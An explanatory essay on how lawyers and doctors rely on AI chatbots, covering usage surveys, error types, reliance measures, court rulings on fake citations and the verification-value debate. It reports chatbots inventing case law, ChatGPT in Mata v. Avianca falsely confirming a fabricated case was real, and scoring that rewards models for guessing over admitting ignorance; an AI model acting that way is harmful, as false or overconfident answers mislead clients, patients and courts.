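# When to rely on AI chatbots in law and medicine: evidence, supervision and the skills of checking

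## What it means to trust a chatbot by the right amount

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary written language. They use large language models, which are trained on text and produce answers word by word. Lawyers use chatbots for research, letters and contracts, doctors use them to look up treatments and drugs, and students of both professions use them to study. The answers are often right but sometimes seriously wrong, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Anyone who uses a chatbot at work therefore has to decide how much to rely on it, for which tasks and after what checks.

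The fullest count of users comes from medicine. OpenEvidence, an American platform, answers clinical questions with a language model and links the answers to published sources. On 15 October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on about 950,000 US clinicians who had asked it about 271 million questions since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Questions per user rose from 18 a month to nearly 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian account of the study. A third of the physicians' questions concerned treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

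Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of these questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, as expected for doctors who treat all kinds of conditions. Even in the specialty with the lowest share, about a third of the questions came from clinicians poorly placed to judge the answer from memory. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

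The study counted users but did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the platform, as the French-language post *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out. These ties matter less for a count of users than they would for a test of accuracy.

The only data on lawyers come from surveys. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), which surveyed 506 attorneys between November 2025 and January 2026, reports that 70% of law firm attorneys use AI at least once a week. The share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Surveys with different samples and wording give different figures. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 lawyers use AI at work. Mach's *New survey finds just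 over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (2026) reports regular use by 54% of young Canadian lawyers and 48% of American lawyers who graduated in the same year.

AI use is more common among students than in either profession. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 UK undergraduates used AI in December 2025 and that 94% used it to help with assessed work, though only 12% put AI-written text directly into that work. The sample covers all subjects, so the figures for law and medicine alone may differ. Among the Canadian lawyers in Mach's report, who graduated in 2022, 97% had used no AI tools during their studies.

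### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If *x* is the question and *y* the answer, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, then the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

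$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent and it has written "as the court held in". If its training text discussed a real case on this point many times, that case's name will probably come next. Otherwise the chatbot will still produce a name, because the procedure always yields a next token. A plausible surname, a "v." and a plausible year fit the pattern of a citation as well as a real case does, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the case exists. The answers are often right because much of the training text is true and developers train models further to prefer correct answers. But the same process produces the smooth grammar and professional tone whether the content is right or wrong, so fluency is no sign of truth. Some newer models write out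 long working before they answer, but they generate it in the same way, and an early mistake can carry through to the end.

A chatbot would help its users by sounding more confident when its answer is more likely to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define a model as calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Suppose two models are each right nine times in ten, but only one expresses doubt when its answers are more likely to be wrong. Its users know which answers to check more carefully, while users of the other model have to check every answer or risk relying on a wrong one.

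Training can push models towards uniform confidence. Developers tune a raw model to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a model from 2023, as evidence that this tuning harms calibration even where it improves accuracy. Test scoring adds to the problem, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does, so training a model to maximise its score encourages it to guess. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. A lawyer or doctor could not use those reports to find out how often the models are right when they sound confident.

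In retrieval, a program first searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the question. The model then generates an answer from this longer text, with links to the passages. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system for skin diseases called CORA, described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again.

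On exam-style questions, retrieval barely improved GPT-5's accuracy, from 92.7% to 93.0%, but raised the weaker Gemma 3's from 76.9% to 85.5%. Both models gained more on questions from case reports published after they were trained, with GPT-5 rising from 77.1% to 80.5% and Gemma 3 from 37.5% to 60.2%, as we would expect if retrieval mainly supplies facts missing from the training text. However, the comparison excludes more than half of the questions, because the team kept only those for which the search had found enough material within three rounds.

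Retrieval also gives the user sources to open and read, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy. But the model still generates the answer, and it can attach a link to a sentence that the linked document doesn't support.

### Four kinds of error

A lawyer might ask a chatbot whether a client who slipped on a shop's wet floor can still sue. The answer may cite a judgment that no court ever gave. This is an *invented source*, and the lawyer can detect it within minutes by searching a case database.

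The answer may instead cite a real judgment but misreport it, for instance by presenting a judge's passing remark as the ruling. The lawyer has to read the judgment to catch a *misreported source*.

A chatbot's answer may also contain a *misapplied rule*. For example, it may correctly state that a claimant has three years from the accident to sue, but conclude that the client is too late, when the client was a child at the time and local law counts the three years from adulthood. Checking the general rule won't reveal this mistake, so the lawyer has to know the client's file as well as the law to catch it.

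An *error of omission* is even harder to catch. For example, a chatbot may cite a real case, report it accurately and apply it sensibly, but fail to mention that a higher court overruled it last year. The lawyer could check every statement in the answer and find nothing false. To notice the omission, the lawyer has to know what the answer should have included, or search without the chatbot's help.

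Chatbots make the same errors in medicine. They may cite a clinical trial that never took place, reverse the result of a real one, or recommend a standard adult dose for a patient whose kidneys can't clear the drug. When advising on a new headache in a 75-year-old, they may leave out the blood tests for giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness.

Chatbot errors are commonly called *hallucinations*, meaning output that is false or unsupported but stated as fact. The term covers invented and misreported sources. It doesn't fit misapplied rules well and doesn't cover omissions at all, so a tool can have a low hallucination rate and still give dangerous advice.

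Studies of OpenEvidence show that a chatbot's answers can contain errors of interpretation even when its citations are real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that the platform returned to 150 standard prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early studies, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation where the citations were accurate. A doctor who checks only that a cited article exists has ruled out only fabrication, which seems to be the error this tool is least likely to make.

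### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers studied misplaced dependence on machines long before chatbots, in settings such as aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It defines misuse as depending on automation too much, disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped, and abuse as designers and managers automating a task without regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result.

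In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust* is the attitude of expecting the machine to help when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is the act of using the machine's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A junior doctor at the end of a night shift may act on an answer she doubts because she has no time to do otherwise, and a lawyer who trusts a chatbot may not use it because a client forbids it.

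There is a hint of this gap in the Law360 survey. Among firm attorneys who used AI three or more times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, while such frequent use became much more common. Feeling positive about AI isn't quite the same as trusting it. Also, many of the frequent users in 2026 were not in that group in 2025, so perhaps nobody changed their mind.

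*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right on a given task. Lee and See added that trust can be too coarse. Someone with one general opinion of "AI" will trust it equally to summarise a contract and to find every case that contradicts an argument, even if a given tool does one well and the other badly. A user's calibration is separate from the model's, although users can calibrate their trust more easily when the model's output indicates how uncertain it is.

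In terms of behaviour, *over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance. But over-reliance can also occur without it, as when a careful doctor reads and weighs the sources and is still persuaded of something false. Telling that doctor to pay more attention would not fix the problem.

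The usual safeguard is *verification*, which means checking output against sources that don't depend on the chatbot. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure doesn't count. A law firm or hospital can also set up a *supervision arrangement*, which fixes who drafts, who checks, who signs and who is answerable, so that individuals don't have to decide this themselves.

### Counting good and bad reliance

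Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people to answer each question twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023) explains that measuring how often people follow correct advice is misleading, because it counts people as relying well even when they would have given the right answer anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes, among other measures, the share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer, but this measure doesn't distinguish switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

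Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates, both calculated only from cases where the person's choice could change the outcome. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the percentage of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the percentage in which the person kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%.

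Suppose a lawyer answers 100 questions. In 20 of them she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 15, so her RAIR is 15/20, or 75%. In 8 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her RSR is 4/8, or 50%. In the other 72, she and the AI are both right or both wrong, and for simplicity we assume that none of her answers change. She has corrected 15 errors and made 4 new ones, a net gain of 11 correct answers. A report of her accuracy would include only the net gain, so readers would not learn about the 4 new errors.

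The same 100 questions come out differently for people with other habits:

| Habit | RAIR | RSR | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lawyer in the example | 75% | 50% | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Blind acceptance produces one more correct answer here than the lawyer's judgment. This is a general problem with counting correct answers. When the AI is more accurate than the person, someone who judges its answers moderately well can score lower than someone who accepts them all. Whether this favours blind acceptance depends on how harmful the errors are. If replacing a correct answer with a wrong one does more than 1.25 times the harm of leaving an existing error uncorrected, the lawyer's judgment does less harm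 overall. Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous mistake, although the distinction may not matter to a patient harmed by a doctor's own error.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied such measures to language models, using questions that included some from the American law school admission test. It adds a ratio that does reflect judgment, the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. For the lawyer, that is 0.75 divided by 0.50, or 1.5. For the person who accepts everything, it is 1, because that person switches whether the advice is right or wrong.

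Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology make 736 decisions, first alone and then with CORA, which for this part ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA right (RAIR 64.3%), and they kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA wrong (RSR 64.6%). By the ratio just described, they were about 1.8 times as likely to adopt right advice as wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart, but far from perfectly. Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought the citations supported CORA's answer.

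These measures have limits in daily practice. They require the user to answer first without the chatbot, and a doctor who turns to a chatbot outside her own field may never form an answer of her own. They also suit questions with a single correct answer better than a ten-page memorandum whose fault is a missing case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds only limited work on whether they remain valid from one field to another.

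There are three competing views on when a lawyer or doctor may rely on a chatbot. The first is that the professional must check everything and take responsibility for it. The second is that, in serious work, this checking cancels the benefit of using the chatbot. The third is that reliance should depend on the tool's measured performance on the task. Their supporters disagree about how often the answers are wrong, whether users notice the errors, how much of the saved time checking uses up, and how prolonged reliance affects the skill needed to check.

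## The view that a professional must check everything and answer for it

Courts, bar associations and medical boards generally hold that a professional may use a chatbot but must check its output and answer for the result. The lawyer who signed the filing or the doctor who treated the patient is responsible for any errors, whatever tool they used. On this view, nobody has to work out how far to trust a chatbot, because nobody should act on its output until a professional has checked it.

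### Two judgments on invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Their client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel.

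Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the reply, had only ever practised in state courts, and his firm's database gave him little access to federal cases. So he asked ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on such claims, and it supplied them. Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases.

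Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge ordered LoDuca to produce the opinions, and he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. By then Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it. He also asked ChatGPT at some point whether the case was real, and the reply was yes.

The duty they breached long predates chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca had made no inquiry. Schwartz said he had never imagined that ChatGPT could make up cases. Castel rejected this excuse because Schwartz had read the other side's brief and had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. Castel concluded that Schwartz had strong reason to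 suspect the cases were fake and avoided confirming it.

Because Castel had raised sanctions on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith, and he wrote that sloppy research alone would only have been unreasonable. He gave weight to the lawyers' standing by the fake cases for weeks and to LoDuca's lie about a holiday to gain time. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

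The English High Court stated the duty more broadly in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where Dame Victoria Sharp gave judgment on two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had drafted a homeless man's claim against his local council. She cited five cases that didn't exist and wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed his application, although the statute permits this without requiring it. She denied using AI for her research. The court concluded, without deciding which, that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. It referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and may have been poorly supervised.

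In the other case, a claimant seeking £89.4 million from a bank had done his own legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. Many of the real cases didn't contain the words quoted from them or didn't support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge hearing the application, which helped persuade the court that the solicitor hadn't known that some cases were invented.

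Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. These sources include the official databases of legislation and judgments, the Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research. The barrister argued that her legal principles were sound even if the cases were not, but the court replied that this missed the point. It also did not accept a lack of paid databases as much of an excuse, since anyone can search the National Archives' collection of judgments.

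The solicitor was not in contempt, which requires knowing that the material is false or having no honest belief that it is true. He honestly didn't know it was false, but he had still breached his duty to check it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) describes a similar later English case, in which the judge saw a serious lack of care rather than dishonesty.

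Neither court objected to the use of AI itself. Castel found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, a peer-reviewed article on *Ayinde*, interprets the English judgment as rejecting both a ban on AI and uncritical endorsement of it.

### The duties in ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), goes through a lawyer's duties one by one. It is advisory and interprets model rules, which each state adopts in its own version.

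*Competence* requires a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, though not technical expertise. It also requires verification, how much depending on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer using a tool to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller sample and found them accurate.

*Confidentiality* requires a client's informed consent before the lawyer enters the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter doesn't count as informed consent. Checking the output can't prevent the harm, which occurs when the lawyer enters the information. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a British immigration decision, the Upper Tribunal treated uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as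 ChatGPT as making them public.

*Candour to the court* requires lawyers to review citations and analysis before filing and to correct any false statement they have already made. Under the opinion, the errors to look for include failures to cite controlling authority as well as invented material.

*Supervision* requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors to make sure that lawyers and other staff are trained to follow them.

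Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes entering the facts and an AI tool drafts a pleading, the client pays for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft. Lawyers generally can't charge clients for learning how to use the tool.

### Court rules on citations

In 2026, several American courts added explicit duties to check citations. Under a rule change the Supreme Court of Florida made on 28 May, people who sign a court document now represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (*Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Until then, attorneys certified only that they accepted responsibility for the document and had followed the rules of procedure, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*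 (2026). Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 15 June and exposes people without a lawyer to sanctions as well.

People who sign court filings in Florida make this promise whether or not they used AI. The Florida Supreme Court also overrode local orders that required filers to disclose AI use, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Other courts have written rules specifically for AI users. New York requires them to understand the tool's capabilities and limitations and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings, as Black explains in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026).

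Connecticut's rules committee proposed a similar duty in April, according to Sawicki's *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (2026). The state's judges now require independent verification of all citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced, and those who ignore the requirement can lose their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. On 25 November, Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had taken the unprecedented step of requiring human review of all filings that use AI. A Pennsylvania committee is still considering a rule, according to the Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

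The Upper Tribunal has the most precise wording. Its judicial review form now requires a legal representative to confirm that every authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the proposition it is cited for. The third requirement covers misreported sources as well as invented ones.

None of these promises covers a case that the filer left out. English solicitors have a duty to tell the court about relevant cases, but only those they know about. If a chatbot omits an important precedent that the solicitor has never heard of, the solicitor can comply with that duty without telling the court about the precedent.

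### The medical version

In the United States, state medical boards discipline doctors. In April 2024, their federation, the FSMB, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* with the approval of delegates from the country's 70 medical and osteopathic boards (FSMB, 2024). The policy isn't binding, as JD Supra notes, but the boards can regulate physicians who use AI.

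The Federation of State Medical Boards holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm. Having to justify a departure in this way could make a busy doctor slightly more likely to agree with the AI, although the policy also expects doctors to document in the patient's record how they used the output.

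Doctors may use a "black box", a tool too complex for anyone to follow step by step, but they must still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. This is difficult with a chatbot because it generates its explanation word by word, just as it generated the answer, and the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. Doctors can more easily justify following the advice on medical grounds, by citing a guideline, a trial or the patient's test results.

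The FSMB adopted this policy early in OpenEvidence's rapid growth. Ahpra, the Australian agency that regulates health practitioners, took the same position in guidance later in 2024. The agency holds practitioners responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and tells them to apply human judgment to any AI output.

### Why supporters think the duty is enough

The duty to check doesn't depend on which model the professional used. Developers release new models every few months, and a lawyer can rarely find out how often the latest one fails on her kind of question. But she can check in an official database whether a case exists, whatever tool suggested it. Another English tribunal had recommended telling the chatbot not to answer if it was unsure. Sharp doubted that this materially reduced the risk and called checking against an authoritative source the critical safeguard.

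The duty also protects people who can't check for themselves. A homeless man can't be expected to know whether a housing precedent is real, and a chatbot can't lose a licence for getting it wrong. If professionals could blame the tool, clients and patients would suffer the consequences of errors they couldn't have prevented.

Professionals can't escape blame by pointing to each other, either. LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT. In the homelessness case, the law centre that had hired the barrister didn't check her citations because its staff never imagined that a barrister would cite cases that didn't exist. The court referred the centre's solicitor to his regulator as well, mainly because he had done too little after the council's lawyers raised the problem. The Upper Tribunal considers that a supervisor who lets a junior's fake citations through is likely to be more culpable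 than a lawyer who fails to check his own work.

Finally, people who will be penalised for an error have a reason to look for it. Someone who thinks only about money will check a citation if the check costs less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the citation is false and gets noticed, and *L* is the resulting loss. Suppose a check costs £20 of a lawyer's time and a fake citation costs her £2,000, the sum that the barrister and the law centre each had to pay in *Ayinde*. If *p* is one in ten, skipping the check costs her £200 on average, so she checks. If *p* is one in a thousand, skipping it costs her £2, so she doesn't. Her motive to check therefore weakens as chatbots improve, unless the penalties grow. Referral to a regulator can cost far more than £2,000, which strengthens the motive. But *p* also depends on someone else reading the work. In court, the opponent has good reason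 to look up the citations, whereas a doctor may be the only person who reads a chatbot's answer to her question.

The threat of punishment clearly hasn't prevented enough errors so far. Sharp found that publishing guidance was insufficient on its own, and the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, after *Ayinde* had been widely reported. The threat may well have prevented some errors, since more lawyers were probably using AI by then and nobody can count the fake citations that worried lawyers caught before filing.

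### The duty to check and the ability to check

The main objection to this view is that a duty to check doesn't create the ability to check. The leading cases hardly test this objection, because a simple search was enough to expose the fake citations, and the lawyers either didn't do one or, like Schwartz, kept quiet about the result. Omissions, such as a recent ruling or a necessary blood test, are harder to notice. Clinicians often ask OpenEvidence about matters outside their field, where they may not know what a complete answer should contain. The threat of losing their licence may make them search for longer, but it won't give them that knowledge.

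Supporters reply that professionals have always answered for the work of juniors. Castel opens his order by observing that good lawyers get help from junior lawyers and students, and Sharp compares AI research to the work of a trainee. A senior lawyer can't repeat everything a trainee has done, so she gives him suitable tasks, asks how he searched and reads the riskiest parts closely. If she can't judge the result, she finds a colleague who can or turns the work down. Supporters conclude that being unable to check an answer is no defence, because a professional who can't check it shouldn't act on it.

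That is a good answer to the lawyer who signs work outside her competence. It is less convincing about errors that nobody suspects, which are harder to find in a chatbot's work than in a trainee's. A trainee can say which databases he searched and where he had doubts, and his own career suffers if he lies. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, he got a confident false answer.

Supervisors read a trainee's work less closely once he has proved reliable. Formal Opinion 512 similarly lets a successful test on a sample replace a full check of contract summaries. But a lawyer who relies on such a test is no longer checking everything, so she needs to know how well the tool performs on that task. If she checks every answer in full, she does not need to know this, but the checking may take as long as doing the work herself.

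## The view that checking cancels the benefit in serious work

The fullest statement of the case for restraint is *The Verification-Value Paradox* (October 2025), by Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland. Yuvaraj argues that lawyers often gain almost nothing from chatbots once they have checked the output properly. He agrees with the courts that lawyers must check what they file, but he thinks the profession has underestimated how much work checking takes. Some law and medical teachers worry more about students, who don't yet know enough to check the output.

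### Yuvaraj's argument

Yuvaraj defines the value of a chatbot to a lawyer by subtraction:

$$\text{net value} = \text{efficiency gain} - \text{verification cost}$$

Yuvaraj claims that as the efficiency gain from AI rises, the need to check its output rises too, so the net value is often negligible. The efficiency gain covers savings in time, salaries and other resources. The verification cost is the cost of checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance, according to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* (2025), in which Stephen Embry and Melissa Rogozinski quote Yuvaraj's paper at length.

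Yuvaraj starts from the point that a language model reproduces patterns in its training text, with nothing to tie its output to the facts. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for the news site Newsroom, he cites a finding that tools made for law firms hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The figures appear to come from *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), a study of research tools from Westlaw and other legal publishers, and they are weak evidence of how the versions now on sale perform.

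The models are also opaque. A lawyer can't see how the model got from her question to its answer, so she can't look for the step where it went wrong.

Lawyers have a paramount duty to be honest and not to mislead the court, so Yuvaraj concludes that they must "exhaustively verify" anything a model produces.

The claims about the models are empirical. Tests can confirm them, and better models could make them less true. The claim about duty is normative, so no test of a chatbot could refute it, although courts and bar associations decide how much checking the duty requires. Yuvaraj's argument also depends on the empirical claim that thorough checking uses up about as much as the chatbot saves. He calls this a hypothesis in his commentary.

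Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, don't expect AI to lower legal bills automatically, partly because people still have to oversee the work. MIT Sloan describes a model by economists who expect the same problem across the economy, because AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge.

### Whether the conclusion follows

If chatbots make errors that lawyers must find, checking always takes some time, but not necessarily nearly all the time the chatbot saved. Suppose a chatbot saves a lawyer five hours on a memorandum and she spends three hours checking it, for a net saving of two hours. On a memorandum twice as long, it might save ten hours and need six hours of checking, so the net saving would double to four hours even though checking took twice as long. The benefit disappears only if checking takes about an hour for every hour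 saved, and none of Yuvaraj's premises establishes that.

Embry and Rogozinski imagine a lawyer who gives a chatbot research that would have taken her ten hours and then checks its 25 citations, which they think could take eight hours or more. That figure is a guess, and eight hours of checking would still leave her nearly two hours ahead. Reading 25 cases to check them shouldn't take longer than reading them during ordinary research, when she would also have had to find them.

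Checking for omissions could use up the rest of the benefit. Yuvaraj counts completeness as part of verification, and a lawyer who searches for missing precedents as thoroughly as she would have without the chatbot has done the research anyway. His argument is therefore most convincing for errors of omission, although the reprimands he mentions in his commentary were for errors such as fake and misquoted cases, which take less work to catch.

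Yuvaraj also argues that the need to check grows with the importance of the work. Higher stakes make more checks worthwhile, as *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues of lawyers who face sanctions, but they don't make each check slower. Looking up a case takes as long in a parking dispute as in a murder appeal. In *The paradox of the value of verification*, an article on the Spanish bar's website, Ramirez (2025) instead attributes the extra checking time to the complexity of the work. Important work is often complex, but a claim worth millions can depend on a filing deadline that a lawyer can check in minutes.

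The duty may also require less than exhaustive checking. The American Bar Association's opinion, for example, lets a lawyer check less once she has tested a tool on similar work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) uses the term "Yuvaraj's paradox" for the position of a lawyer who can't run such a test and so must either verify everything or accept a significant risk. On this account, the paradox results from a lack of evidence about the tools, and better evidence would weaken it. But that evidence goes out of date when developers change their models, which they sometimes do without changing the name. An English lawyer must also still check the authorities she cites in court, even if the tool has done well on a sample.

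Software could take over some of the checking, but Yuvaraj argues that automated checkers may have the same flaws as the tools they check, and two studies partly support him. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which the researchers had inserted hallucinations. The best scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that falls when a checker misses errors or raises false alarms. Misreported sources were the hardest to detect, and they are also slow for a lawyer to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) concludes that checkers can shorten a lawyer's review if they clearly separate the easy citations from the difficult ones, but that lawyers who accept a model's reasoning at face value may miss errors.

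Yuvaraj has another reason for restraint. He thinks the real issue is what kind of people lawyers should be, and he wants them to put truth and service to others above shortcuts. Monash University's *CLARS Visiting Scholar Seminar* (2025) reports that he has since developed this into a broader theory that administering the law is a relationship between minds that automation can't replace. Measurements of time saved couldn't refute this argument, but it's a weak objection to a lawyer who uses a chatbot openly and checks its work carefully.

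### The reply on Slaw

On 20 November 2025 the Canadian legal magazine Slaw published a critique, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*. The main criticism is that Yuvaraj offers no new measurements. He has no data showing that lawyers take longer to verify cases from a chatbot than cases they found in other ways, and no study that timed lawyers at work.

The critic also argues that the tools' value varies by task. Firms buy them to speed up parts of their files, so a poor result in legal research doesn't show how useful they are for other work. Yuvaraj's 28-page paper has only one paragraph on in-house and transactional lawyers, who may never appear in court.

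Yuvaraj can accept much of this, since he says only that the net value is "often" negligible and that technology can be useful in some contexts. An article in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes a distinction he might also make, between low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to check, and core legal work, which takes a lot. But his commentary applies the hypothesis to research, drafting and document review, which make up much of what law firms want chatbots for. Evidence about research can't settle whether the hypothesis holds for drafting or document review.

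The critic also doesn't regard checking as new work, since lawyers already check juniors' memos, expert reports and even partners' drafts. Even if a chatbot's draft is only 60% good, the critic thinks editing and verifying it is faster than writing from scratch. The critic refers to a study of firms that use these tools but gives none of its figures, so the critique has no more data on how long checking takes than the paper it attacks.

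A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that textbooks and case indexes don't contain invented cases, whereas lawyers can waste a good deal of time looking for a case that a chatbot made up. The commenter also thought that the burden of checking comes as much from what a chatbot omits as from what it includes. The commenter defended Yuvaraj but thought the paradox arose only in "certain situations".

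The critic calls it negligence to use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for legal research, and says that newer legal tools, with retrieval and citation checks, have made the old error rates out of date. This is a good reason not to treat 17% to 33% as a current figure, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. *Who Checks the Citations?* found no consistent fall in citation hallucinations across eight generations of ChatGPT, although specialised legal tools may have improved more.

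The critique is also right that people make mistakes without AI, and Yuvaraj's formula leaves this out. If a chatbot leads a lawyer to a precedent she would have missed, her client is better off even if the work takes her as long as before.

### The case for keeping chatbots from beginners

A senior lawyer who checks a chatbot's memorandum draws on years of reading cases, but a first-year student would have to learn the subject first. The University of Chicago Law School wrote in July 2026 that students' ability to judge AI output is "at its nadir" in the first year. In 2026–27 it is trying out exams without internet access and a ban on laptops, tablets and phones in the core first-year classes, with some exceptions. In the first-year writing course, students learn to write without AI as a foundation and also practise using it for research and revision.

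UC Berkeley's law school went further. From summer 2026, it bars students from using AI to conceptualize, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit graded work unless the instructor allows it, according to Legaltech Monitor's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026). They may still use it to find sources and prepare for class. Chris Hoofnagle, one of the policy's main authors, says that students must do the basic work themselves, "lest they never develop the ability to judge for themselves".

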